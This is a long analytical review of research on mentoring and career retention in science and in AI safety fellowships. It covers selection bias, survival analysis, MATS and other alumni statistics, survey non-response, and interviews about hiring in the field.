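Suppose that 100 strong students each have an 80% chance of staying in research and 100 average students each have a 40% chance, whoever supervises them. Famous mentors take on 75 of the strong students and 25 of the average ones, and less famous mentors take the rest. On average, 70 of the famous mentors' 100 students stay (60 strong and 10 average), compared with 50 of the other mentors' 100 (20 strong and 30 average). Famous mentors appear to raise retention by 20 percentage points, but the whole difference comes from which students they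 took on.

Researchers usually try to fix this by matching, or comparing students who had similar records at the start. Matching removes the false effect only if the records capture what the mentors saw. If early publications correctly identify a student as strong or average 80% of the time, then among students with good early records, 77% of the famous mentors' students would stay, compared with 63% of the others. Among students with weak records, the rates would be 57% and 43%. Famous mentors would still seem to raise the share who stay by 14 points in both groups. Matching would have removed less than a third of the error, and adding more students would make the estimate more precise without removing the rest.

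### Big groups and small groups

Of the findings from career records, the one about the size of a supervisor's group bears most directly on who stays. In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022) linked the Academic Family Tree, a website where volunteers record who trained whom, to publication data for 309,654 chemists, physicists and neuroscientists. They measured the size of a student's group by counting everyone the same mentor had trained within five years of that student's graduation. Within each graduation year, they classed the quarter of students with the most fellow trainees as coming from "big" groups and the quarter with the fewest as coming from "small" ones.

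Xing and colleagues counted people as surviving in academia if they trained at least one student within 25 years. By this measure, people from big groups have survived less often than people from small groups since the 1940s or 1950s, depending on the subject. In physics in 1990, the survival rate was 61% for small groups and 33% for big ones, according to Physics World. The final version, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025), draws on more data. Slashdot reports that it covers 1.5 million scientists and found survival rates 38 to 48% lower for large groups between the 1980s and 1995.

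Those who survived a big group later did better than survivors of small groups. They trained more students, received more citations a year and were more likely to be among the most cited scientists. Some of this difference must come from selection. If two groups have equally talented students and identical training, but one keeps its best 33% and the other its best 61%, the average survivor is at about the 83rd percentile of talent in the first group and the 69th in the second.

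But a harsher filter can't be the whole explanation. In chemistry and physics in the early 1990s, people from big groups were more likely to train more than about five students, even counting everyone who dropped out as having trained none. A filter that only removes people could not have raised the share who trained that many. Either big groups gave a few students something extra, or they attracted more students who wanted to run big groups of their own. In neuroscience, people from big groups had no such advantage.

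Xing and colleagues think the explanation is the mentor's attention. In their matched comparisons, belonging to a big group was the most significant predictor of dropping out, and students whose mentors published more each year also dropped out more often. Within big groups, students who stayed had written more papers with the mentor than those who dropped out. Small groups showed no noticeable difference, perhaps because everyone got some of the mentor's time.

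Students' career plans might explain the lower survival. A chemist who wants to work in industry may prefer a large, well-equipped group, and she would count as a dropout for leaving academia even if she did chemistry research at a drug company all her life. Selection by ability probably does not explain it, since famous mentors with big groups should attract stronger students, which would make the mentors look better than they are.

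The volunteer records could also be biased. If people enter every student of a well-known professor but only the successful students of an obscure one, the obscure professor's group will look small and its survival rate will look high. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that missing records could distort group size. They got similar results when they defined survival as still publishing ten years after graduation, but that check would not remove this selection bias.

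### Careers that are not over yet

Retention is hard to measure for people who started recently, because someone who finished training last year and is still in the field may leave next year. Statisticians call such a career "censored" because its end has not been observed. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, was designed for this problem.

In an invented example, 100 people completed a programme at different times over three years. In their first year after it, 10 leave the field. Another 30 finished only a year ago, so nothing more is known about them. Of the 60 people left to observe in the second year, 9 leave and 21 reach the end of their records. The remaining 30 enter the third year, and 3 of them leave.

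Dividing everyone still in the field by everyone who ever took part gives 78/100, or 78%, which overestimates retention because it treats people who have had one year to leave as if they had had three. Dropping everyone with an incomplete record leaves 27 who stayed and 22 who left, or 55%. That underestimates retention because it keeps all the early leavers and discards most of the people who were still in the field.

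The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses each person for as long as anyone could observe them. It works out the share who stayed in each year among those still under observation at its start, then multiplies the shares:

*S*(3) = (1 − 10/100) × (1 − 9/60) × (1 − 3/30) = 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 69%.

The 69% estimate is right only if people whose records stop early are as likely to leave later as people whose records continue. That may not hold in a fast-growing field, where recent cohorts could be larger and face more competition for jobs. If so, 69% would be too optimistic for them. The estimate would also be too high if people who left the field were harder to find and the analyst treated them as censored. Ginther and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that the seven economists they could not locate were not on the tenure track.

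A more complex version, the Cox model, estimates how much a factor such as group size multiplies the chance of leaving at each point in a career. Xing and colleagues call their work a survival analysis, but they didn't need either method because they included only people who graduated by 1995, which gave everyone at least 25 years to train a student. They then used ordinary logistic regression on the matched data. The cutoff avoids censoring, but it means that the most recent graduates in the study entered the job market three decades ago.

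### Younger and older advisors

*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026) gives newer evidence, with a shorter follow-up. It covers 250,838 pairs of advisors and students at 312 American universities and tracks whether students who earned doctorates between 2006 and 2019 had a faculty job in the United States within five years. Students of early-career advisors had 16% higher odds than students of mid-career advisors and 28% higher odds than students of late-career advisors. If 10% of the late-career advisors' students got faculty jobs, 28% higher odds would mean that only about 12% of the early-career advisors' students did.

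Students of younger advisors also published more and had more citations, which accounted for part of their advantage in the job market. Students of late-career advisors did better at keeping their advisor's contacts. In mathematics and computing, they had 24% higher odds of later writing a paper with one of the advisor's collaborators, without the advisor. In medicine, their odds were lower.

Hong and colleagues also report that, among students who got faculty jobs, those with more senior advisors were more likely to get them at highly ranked universities. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a few combinations of subject and university rank, with confidence intervals that barely exclude zero. With five subjects, three tiers of university and two comparisons between career stages, one or two such results would be likely by chance.

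These findings may reflect how much attention mentors give their students more than how old the mentors are, since senior professors tend to have bigger groups and more administrative work. When Xing and colleagues accounted for group size, having a more senior mentor was associated with slightly better survival in chemistry and neuroscience and slightly worse survival in physics. The two studies used different periods and outcomes, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think a senior mentor with few students is a bad choice.

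### Closeness, independence and contacts

Working closely with a mentor appears to help more during training than afterwards. In *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026) examined 239,931 mentor-student pairs in the biosciences and how often the students published in 6,847 highly cited journals, under 3% of the total. Students who wrote a larger share of their papers with their mentor, or had more fellow students, published in these journals more often during training and less often afterwards.

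This can be true even though survivors of big groups had written more papers with their mentors, because Xing and colleagues counted joint papers, whereas Zeng and colleagues calculated them as a share of all the student's papers. A student who wrote five of ten papers with the mentor has more joint papers, but a lower share of them, than a student who wrote two papers, both with the mentor. The first student may be both well supervised and independent.

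Zeng and colleagues also found that people who kept working with co-authors from their training later published more in the top journals. To avoid counting the same papers as both cause and effect, the researchers measured these ties in the first three years after graduation and publications from the fourth year onwards. People who were already doing well may still have found it easier to keep their collaborators. Zeng and colleagues also say that the study does not measure retention. Someone who stops publishing in highly cited journals may have a good research job.

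*The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses about half a million mentoring records to study how far students should move from their mentor's subject. It groups each mentor's and student's papers into topics based on which papers are cited together. Students who moved a moderate distance away were cited most. The most successful often began on their mentor's secondary topics and then developed their own. Writing too many papers directly with the mentor was associated with lower impact, and working with the mentor's collaborators with higher impact.

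The data set includes only people who had published at least 20 papers. Like the Coles' sample of physicists, it leaves out most people who left early, so it can't show whether independence helps people stay. Moving away from a mentor's topic could end many careers early and make a few people famous.

In *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) paired junior researchers in four disciplines who had similar early records, but only one of whom had written a paper with a top-cited scientist. The researchers with a top-cited co-author kept an advantage for the rest of their careers and were more likely to become top-cited themselves. Merton's theory of cumulative advantage predicts this, but the same caution applies here, because a top scientist may have chosen the more promising of two people whose records looked alike.

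The advantage of having a famous co-author was greatest for juniors at less prestigious institutions, Livan and his co-authors report. It made no difference for people already in the top 10% for institutional prestige, productivity and citations, according to Times Higher Education. If the effect is real, contact with leading researchers helps people with few other advantages the most. But selection could also distort the comparison most for this group, because a top scientist who agrees to work with an unknown student from an obscure university has probably seen something exceptional in her.

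### What happens when a star dies

Close ties to a leading scientist help insiders, but they may discourage outsiders from entering the subfield. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* by studying 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, at a median age of 61. These deaths come closer to an experiment than most events in a scientific career because their timing has little to do with whether outsiders were about to enter a subfield, especially for the 41% that were sudden.

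Azoulay and colleagues identified the subfields in which each star had recently worked, using an algorithm that groups papers by content and ignores who wrote or cited them. They matched these with similar subfields whose stars had lived. The effect of a death is then

(change in the star's subfield) − (change in the matched subfield),

which removes any growth or decline that was common to both.

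After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published less in the subfield and other scientists published more. Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase from non-collaborators at 8.6% in an earlier version of the study. Much of the new work came from people who had previously worked in other fields and who apparently could have contributed before the star died. This work was unusually likely to become highly cited.

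Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. The stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. The surviving collaborators could be more of an obstacle, as fewer outsiders entered when the collaborators held positions with influence over funding or publication, or when they formed a tight-knit network. Azoulay and colleagues call the evidence on tight-knit networks only suggestive, and such networks may also form in subfields that are technically hard to enter.

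The study counts papers and grants, so it doesn't show how many of the star's collaborators left science and how many just changed subject. Its results do give a reason not to judge a field only by retention. A close group around a respected leader might keep nearly all its members but be bad for the field because other able people never try to join. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. American medical schools alone employ more than 200,000 academics across many small subfields, whereas AI safety is tiny and depends on a few donors.

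### What could apply to a three-month fellowship

The trials are the best guide to fellowships because they show that mentoring doesn't have to last for years to have an effect. Four meetings with an older student, or two days with senior economists, involve much less contact than 12 weeks with a research mentor. Fellowships can also easily include the parts of these programmes that seem to have mattered, such as detailed comments on one's work and peers to stay in touch with.

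The main difference is that a fellow has to find a new position within months, whereas the engineering students already had university places that would last several years and most of the economists had academic jobs. Mentoring only had to help those groups keep or build on their positions. For fellows, effects on belonging may matter less at this stage than they did in Massachusetts, and references and introductions may matter more.

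The benefit of female mentors has been shown only for students at the start of a degree, though it could well carry over to women on mostly male research teams. Dennehy and Dasgupta expect the mentor's sex to matter less as women advance. Mentors are scarce in AI safety, so matching every woman with a female mentor would also give a few senior women a lot of extra work. Using recent fellows as peer mentors would avoid this and be closer to what the trial tested.

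How strongly group size affects survival depends on features of the doctorate. Students in a big group compete for one professor's time for years, and survival in that study means eventually having students of one's own, which many AI safety jobs never involve. The likely cause, too little attention from the mentor, could still affect fellows, perhaps more strongly, since a fellow who gets stuck for three weeks of a twelve-week fellowship has lost a quarter of her time. Fellowship organisers could test this by randomly varying how many fellows each mentor takes.

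The findings about independence and inherited contacts depend on longer relationships than a three-month fellowship provides. If each fellow writes one paper, with her mentor as co-author, everyone in the cohort has written 100% of her fellowship papers with a mentor, so that figure can't help predict who will become independent. The co-authorship finding could apply to fellowships more easily because it requires only one paper with a leading researcher. But its measure of success was citations, which may matter little to a non-profit or a government institute.

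Unlike most doctoral programmes, fellowships could also use a lottery to test their effect, because they have far more applicants than places, like the CeMENT workshops. An organiser could admit the clearly strongest applicants, then hold a lottery among those whom the selectors can't confidently rank. If 60% of the applicants who lost the lottery were still in the field two years later and the fellowship raised that to 70%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One programme might take years to reach that number, but several could pool their results.

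## What alumni records of AI safety fellowships show

No AI safety fellowship has published results from a lottery of this kind, but fellowships do publish counts of where their former fellows work. In most of these counts, between 70% and 90% of former fellows still work in AI safety. MATS has released the most detailed figures.

### From application to extension

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. As MATS (2026) explains in an analysis of its selection process, a language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then graded the rest. For applicants who wanted to do empirical research, the grade was

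0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

The 600 or so applicants with the best grades then applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 others on a waiting list. In practice, an applicant needs some finished research to have a real chance, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

A research manager helps each fellow plan the 10 to 12 weeks with the mentor. Fellows can then apply for an extension, in which they see less of the mentor and usually try to turn their results into a paper. MATS reports that in spring 2024 the extension lasted four months, and fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, generally from one of two donors. Of the 50 who applied, 36 got in. MATS now pays for the extension itself and accepts roughly 80% of applicants, according to its *Autumn 2026*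 programme page.

If this acceptance rate and the 75% continuation rate describe the same cohorts, and everyone accepted takes part, then of every 100 fellows, about 94 apply to continue, 75 continue, 19 are rejected and 6 never apply. So about three quarters of those who stop at this point wanted to continue.

The extension also raises any retention rate that MATS measures early. A fellow on a 12-month extension is still doing MATS-funded safety research almost a year after the main programme ended, so a count at six months would mostly show who got the extension.

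### How many MATS alumni are still in the field

| MATS alumni | When counted | Number covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four cohorts (2021 to 2023) | First half of 2024 | 72 of about 157 | 78% doing alignment work |
| Spring 2024 extension | December 2024 | 18 of 36 | 61% full-time on AI safety |
| Finished before 2025 | Late 2025 | At least 250 | 80% in AI safety or security |
| Finished before 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Not stated | 75% in alignment, transparency and security |

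In the 2024 survey, which has the clearest definitions, MATS asked alumni of its first four cohorts what they were doing. Of the 72 who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control (the study of how to stop a model from doing harm even if it isn't aligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

A researcher with a year's grant and one working unpaid between job applications could both have chosen the answer "independently". One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful. Another was a postdoc working on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. If independent researchers count as staying only when they have funding, between 49% and 78% of respondents stayed.

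Only one respondent, or 1.4%, reported working on capabilities. MATS later listed three alumni who had chosen that answer, two of whom had replied too late to be included in the statistics. One described the job as both alignment and pretraining at Anthropic, and another was helping start-ups meant to improve AI safety, so even the people doing the work found it hard to classify.

In MATS's later career records, the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs is about 8 to 1. If 80% of alumni work in safety, then about 10% work in capabilities, far more than the survey found. Some alumni may have changed jobs since 2024, and those in capabilities jobs may have been less likely to answer a survey about their careers in alignment.

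In a December 2025 announcement, MATS (2025) said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. MATS had advertised the 80% alongside its total of 446 fellows, which could wrongly suggest that about 357 worked in the field. It had also said that more than 200 of the people still in the field worked at organisations such as Anthropic and METR, so there must be at least 250 pre-2025 alumni.

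The cut-off makes the figure more useful because everyone in the group had finished at least about a year earlier, but there is still no fixed follow-up time. MATS (2026) reported the same 80% for the same group in June 2026, so it had either not recounted or found no change.

By that autumn, MATS was reporting that 75% of alumni from before 2026 worked in the field, down five points from the earlier figure. The newer alumni may have been less likely to work in the field, perhaps because many were still looking for jobs, or older alumni may have been leaving it. Suppose, in round numbers, that 300 people finished before 2025 and 150 finished during it. If the older group stayed at 80%, then 65% of the newer group were in the field. If 80% of the newer group were in the field, the older group had dropped to about 73%. The change in wording, from "safety/security" to "alignment, transparency,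 and security", could also account for some of the difference.

A single percentage for all alumni will become harder to interpret. MATS moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026. At 120 fellows per cohort, it would add 360 alumni a year. It trained about 450 in its first four years, so recent graduates would soon make up most of the alumni counted.

The small follow-up of the spring 2024 extension comes closest to surveying alumni at a fixed time after a program. About five months after the extension ended, 11 of the 18 people who replied were working full-time on AI safety, and another four were doing some safety work. The remaining three had no job, university place or other paid position. Most of the group had hoped to join an AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. A third were doing independent research, which some may have seen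 as a stopgap until they found a job.

MATS ran another alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies, but the results are hard to use. Its cohort breakdown of 106 replies implies that about 95% of these people were at an AI safety organisation and about 81% at a frontier AI company. Both figures can describe people's current main employers only if most of the group worked at companies that MATS counted in both categories. MATS's own commentary gives a different figure for safety organisations, 50 to 80% or more.

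Timing is also a problem here, because 33 of the 106 people belonged to the summer 2025 cohort or its extension and were still in the programme or had only just left. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and advises treating the results as an upper bound.

### The alumni who did not reply

The 2024 survey at least has a response rate, and this makes it possible to work out how wrong the 78% could be. If a share *r* of alumni replied, a share *p* of those had stayed, and a share *q* of the others had stayed, then

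true retention rate = *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*.

The MATS alumni survey got 72 replies, a 46% response rate, so about 157 people were eligible. Of these, 56 reported alignment work, 16 reported something else and 85 did not reply. The share working on alignment would be 36% (56/157) if all 85 had left the field and 90% (141/157) if all had stayed. The survey can't narrow that range without an assumption about the people who did not reply.

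The usual margin of error for a survey doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty, because it is calculated as if the people who answer were a random sample, and here they chose whether to answer. Someone who now works in finance has little reason to answer a questionnaire from an alignment fellowship, but someone who needs another grant may want to stay on good terms with the program.

| Share of non-respondents still doing alignment work | True rate |
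|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 78% | 78% |
| 100% | 90% |

Neither end of the range is likely. Some non-respondents had surely stayed, since alumni with demanding jobs at AI companies might well ignore a survey. But the true rate would reach 80% only if 82% of non-respondents had stayed, slightly more than among respondents. A rate in the sixties seems at least as plausible. Under the stricter definition, which counts only jobs and internships, the range is 22% to 76%.

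The same calculation for the 2024 extension gives a range of 31% to 81% in full-time safety work. The range for the 2025 survey would be wider if its response rate was lower. Of the seventeen AI safety training programmes reviewed in 2026, only two had published a response rate for the survey behind their outcome figures.

### A count of 647 profiles

Researchers can avoid the problem of unanswered surveys by looking people up. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 profiles of people who listed at least one of nine fellowships on LinkedIn. The largest groups came from MATS (218); GovAI (118), which trains people in AI governance; and ERA (84), a research fellowship in Cambridge. The nine totals add up to 665, presumably because some people attended more than one fellowship.

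Clay estimates that around 80% were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye who counted as working in the field, without a formal definition. He calls the result directional, and several readers said it was surprisingly high. MATS also reports 80%, but the match is weaker support than it seems because a third of Clay's profiles came from MATS and neither count defines the field precisely.

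Clay's reliance on LinkedIn probably raises his 80% figure. He has no way to find people who leave the fellowship off their profiles. Someone who becomes a product manager may do that, whereas a person who stays in AI safety wants employers to see it. The profiles he used also include people who were still on a fellowship, although he presents the 80% as a figure for alumni.

His figures on repeat fellowships are more reliable because they require less judgement. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards, so 13 had done both.

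| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thinks it inefficient for more than 10% of fellows to do another fellowship afterwards, since all nine programmes are supposed to lead straight to a job. One reader disagreed, arguing that some people need six months of training and funding rather than three. We can't tell from the dataset who is right, because it counts a second fellowship as staying in the field, whether it was a step up or a sign that the first one didn't lead to work. MATS fellows are the least likely of these six groups to do another, which fits the programme's reputation as one of the last steps before a job.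 The 11.1% figure will rise as recent fellows have more time to start another programme.

Repeat fellowships account for only a small part of the gap between the number of fellows graduating in 2026 and the number of new jobs. If one in ten fellows joins another programme, a couple of hundred fewer people need jobs.

When a reader asked how many alumni had gone to the companies building the most advanced models, Clay estimated 4.5%, or about 30 people, not counting anyone on an explicit safety team. Some of the 30 may work on security or policy rather than capabilities. Even if all of them work on capabilities, they would make up less than a quarter of the roughly 130 people Clay counted as no longer in AI safety, so most of those who left apparently went elsewhere, though Clay doesn't report where.

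### Courses and camps for newcomers

Programmes for people at an earlier stage have much lower figures, as expected, since many participants are still finding out whether the subject interests them. In 2022, an online alignment course that BlueDot Impact now runs accepted 342 of 450 applicants. Its organisers judged from the application forms that 18 of those accepted (5%) already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched for all 342 online, sent a survey, and concluded that 123 (37%) were working on safety more or less full-time.

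This method is better than a survey alone because the denominator includes everyone who received an offer, so people the organisers couldn't find lower the rate. But the 37% figure mainly measures entry into the field. The course could have measured retention only for the 18 people who already worked in the field. The organisers subtracted these 18 from 123 to get 105 newcomers, which assumes that all 18 had stayed.

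The organisers also tried to work out whom the course had influenced. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already planned to work in AI safety when they applied. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career, and the organisers believed most of them would not have entered the field without the course. By their estimate, at most 16% of the 123 people in the field were there because of the course.

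AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small project teams for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned an outside study from Arb Research, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which traced 101 participants from three rounds. About half had published something on AI or AI safety. Twenty-one had published nothing on the subject before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project itself. After excluding people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, Arb Research identified eight participants, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers had plausibly changed direction.

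Arb Research also surveyed participants from every round, and 24 of the 249 (about 10%) replied. Four respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it was pivotal for none of the people who did not reply, the rate would be 1.6%. Arb Research preferred the estimate from tracing people and settled on 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence. Seventeen respondents worked in AI safety or had a side project in it, and one had left.

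Other programmes publish only a headline figure. LASR Labs says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. This isn't a retention rate, because it would include someone who took a safety job and left after six months. Talos, which places people in policy jobs, reports 70% (58 of 83 alumni). BlueDot has more recently claimed that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. Unlike most of the other figures, this one has a fixed follow-up period, but it comes with no definition of an impactful role.

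### What the records leave out

Nobody has published the share of a fellowship cohort still in the field one, two and three years after finishing. Clay lists this as a question his dataset could answer, since LinkedIn profiles usually give dates for each job. With those dates, an analyst could use the Kaplan–Meier method, which can include fellows who finished less than three years ago.

The figures also aren't broken down by gender or country, so they can't be used to test Kanter's prediction that people leave more often when few colleagues are like them. Even complete records from one fellowship might not be enough. If 75 women and 225 men had finished a programme and 70% of the women and 80% of the men had stayed, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −2 to +22 points.

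Country of origin could greatly affect who stays in the field, since roughly half of MATS fellows come from outside the United States. MATS noted in its review of the 2024 extension that American rules generally limited foreign fellows to three-month visits, while Britain let some do independent research for up to six months. Fellows from outside the United States consistently said they were worried about visas, location and funding when considering what to do next. A fellow who went home because their visa ran out and found no safety employer there would look the same in the data as one who lost interest.

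The records contain little about why people leave. Near the end of the 2024 extension, MATS asked fellows about their plans and got 16 answers. Most worried that they lacked the technical experience employers wanted and that too many people were competing for too few jobs. Between 30% and 50% mentioned visas, unstable funding or the personal risk of trying to enter the field. Fewer doubted their motivation. These fellows had not left, but their worries suggest that many exits would be about jobs and money rather than a change of mind.

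Some responses to the 2024 survey hint at other reasons. One former fellow said the programme was a slightly negative experience that left them feeling they had no place in the community, and that their interest slowed afterwards. Another was unsure whether to stay in technical research and was thinking of moving to grantmaking or helping to run a fellowship, which would mean leaving research but staying in the field. A programme could learn how common each kind of exit is by asking everyone who left to give one main reason, though it would need replies from the people least inclined to answer.

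### Selection or training

Fellowships cite their retention figures as evidence that they work, and MATS can also cite alumni who credit it with particular results. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, believes his organisation would almost certainly not exist without MATS. In MATS's 2024 survey, 63% of respondents had met a research collaborator through the programme, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

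In the 2025 survey, 32 MATS alumni said the program had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 said it had given them professional connections, and 21 said a mentor had given them a reference. MATS concludes that connections and credentials matter more than skills. Skills were the most common single answer, but the other three had 75 mentions combined. Economists who attended the CeMENT workshops may also have benefited partly from the contacts they made.

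The usual reply, which also applies to famous supervisors, is that a programme this selective would have high retention even if it taught people nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 220 of the 2,200 applicants are highly committed, and that 90% of them will stay in AI safety whether or not they are selected, compared with 30% of the others. If the programme selects 100 committed applicants and 20 others, 96 of the 120 fellows (80%) will stay. Only about 33% of the rejected applicants will, so the fellowship will look very effective even though it had no effect on anyone.

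MATS may not be very good at picking out committed people, since its own analysis suggests that it is not very good at picking out ability. Application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test that strongly predicted who got in did not predict the ratings at all. Part of the reason must be that mentors rated only admitted applicants, and differences within such a selected group are hard to predict.

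Commitment may be easier to spot than ability. Applicants with a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation were more likely to get a place, and MATS also scored applicants on how well their reasons for doing the work fitted its aims. Both criteria favour people already in the field. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Someone willing to do full-time research unpaid would probably have kept looking for another way into the field if they had not got a place.

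MATS says that its main aim is to get talented people into safety careers sooner, and that it deliberately chooses the strongest applicants. It does not claim that all its fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field. On this view, if a fellow would have found a safety job a year later without MATS, the field still gains a year of their work. The evidence for faster careers is modest so far. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. A retention rate can't measure this benefit, because it counts two people who entered the field a year apart in the same way once both are in it.

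Funders have asked people already in or near the field what led them there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports a 2023 survey of 329 people. When asked to name their four main career influences, without prompting, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the funder supported. A quarter named a university group, and 2% named MATS, which was still small in the years the survey mostly covered. The grantmaker acknowledges that some respondents came through those same organisations and knew who was asking. A more serious problem for studying retention is that people who had joined a university group, tried AI safety and left were unlikely to be in the sample, so the survey can't show whether such groups produce more stayers than leavers.

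Selection probably explains a large part of the 80%, though nobody knows how large. Arb Research and the organisers of the 2022 course both looked for people whose direction had changed, and found far fewer than the number who were active in the field. Both studied beginners, who have more room to change direction than MATS fellows do. But a fellowship could still matter later, when a committed researcher has run out of money or has an offer from a company's capabilities team. Her mentor's reference might then determine whether she stays.

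Rejected applicants would be the obvious comparison group, and programmes already hold their names and scores, but none of the 17 programmes reviewed in 2026 had published any follow-up of them. MATS's leaders see difficulties with an experiment that admits applicants by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want to choose their own fellows, a weaker cohort would be a serious loss if powerful AI is only a few years away, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. Programmes could avoid these difficulties by looking up what past applicants near the cut-off are doing now, which would require no change to admissions.

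Such a study would have to account for people who apply again. MATS finds that returning applicants do better than first-time ones, so some of the rejected group will later become fellows, as happened with the economists. One cohort would also be too small, since comparing 120 fellows with the 63 people on the waiting list would reliably detect a difference only if it were at least about 20 percentage points. The result would apply to applicants near the cut-off. The strongest applicants might gain less from a fellowship because they would have found jobs anyway, or more because the best mentors would compete to work with them.

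## What interviews and ethnography show about hiring and informal networks

Alumni records show where former fellows work, but not why employers chose them over other applicants. Researchers have mostly studied that question through interviews. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about technical jobs. In 2026, two people trying to move into AI safety from careers in operations and technology contacted about 20 organisations in the field. They got seven interviews and one written reply, mostly from groups that work on governance or on recruiting and training others. They then held 25 more interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 with organisation leaders and recruiters.

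These samples are small and not random. Most of the 18 professionals got in touch after the first round's results came out. Those results described a route into the field that outsiders could not rely on, so people who had struggled had more reason to come forward. The two interviewers had struggled too, and began with the idea that the field needed new fellowships for people like them. Teichman's sample leans the other way because he spoke only to employers and funders, whom MATS chose from its own knowledge of the field. He calls his report a synthesis of impressions. Accounts that applicants and employers share are therefore more credible than complaints or justifications from one side.

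### Learning how the field talks

Most newcomers meet people in the AI safety community before they meet an employer. Ahmed and colleagues studied this community as an "epistemic culture", sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina's term for the shared values and habits through which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. They examined four channels through which AI safety recruits people and spreads its ideas, and asked what holds the community together. According to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed worked, the same team was also studying how alignment researchers work.

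Online community-building, such as forums and career advice, brings people into the field and steers them towards particular jobs. Forecasts estimate when AI will reach certain abilities and give people a sense of how urgent the work is. Research papers turn moral concerns into technical problems. Prize competitions pay people to work on questions the organisers think important.

Unlike a hospital manager who applies from outside, a student who has spent two years on the forums will know which forecasts and papers people argue about, even if the manager would be better at the job. But Ahmed and colleagues did not study hiring, so their work can't show that anyone missed out on a job for lack of the right vocabulary.

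Newcomers learn much of this through conversation. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) collects tips mainly from one-to-one talks at an effective altruism conference in Oxford. She summarizes them as "Do things. Ideally with other people", because other people help beginners correct their views faster. This advice is harder to follow for people far from the field's main cities. One of the two 2026 interviewers had run operations for small firms in former Soviet countries, and found that he had no local contacts and that his past employers' names meant little to people in AI safety.

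Access to the field's online spaces can also depend on knowing people. Transformer reports that even people with jobs in alignment have to win the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. They can do this, for example, by first posting good work on LessWrong.

### 670 applications for one post

Someone who answers a job advertisement competes with many other applicants. One organisation in the 2026 interviews received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Estimates of how long a recruiter spends on each candidate ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so a first look at all 670 would take between 6 and 56 hours.

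AI has made written applications harder to judge. Recruiters described CVs that matched the job description too closely to be genuine, and one had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs. When anyone can produce a polished application, employers have more reason to rely on what they already know about a person.

It isn't clear how many applicants could do the work. One hiring manager said that at least 20 people in each round looked ready to go straight to the next stage. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, reports anecdotally that almost none of the hundreds who apply for many generalist posts (operations, management and similar work outside research) meet the employer's expectations. These accounts may differ partly because CVs are a poor guide to performance. One organisation found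 that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

Applicants who pass the first screening may face months of further assessment. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including several interviews with leaders, a work trial and two written tests that took eight hours in total. The applicant would have expected a shorter process for a more senior job elsewhere. Another applicant spent weeks on forms and tests, then had a final interviewer who was unfamiliar with that work. Some employers hold tests in person over several days, which is difficult for people who need a visa or time off from a job.

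The two interviewers calculated how much time applicants collectively spend on one vacancy. If 500 people each spend four hours applying, they spend 2,000 hours in total, and the people who don't get the job account for all but four of them. Even if nine in ten applications took no real effort, the other 50 applicants would still spend 200 hours.

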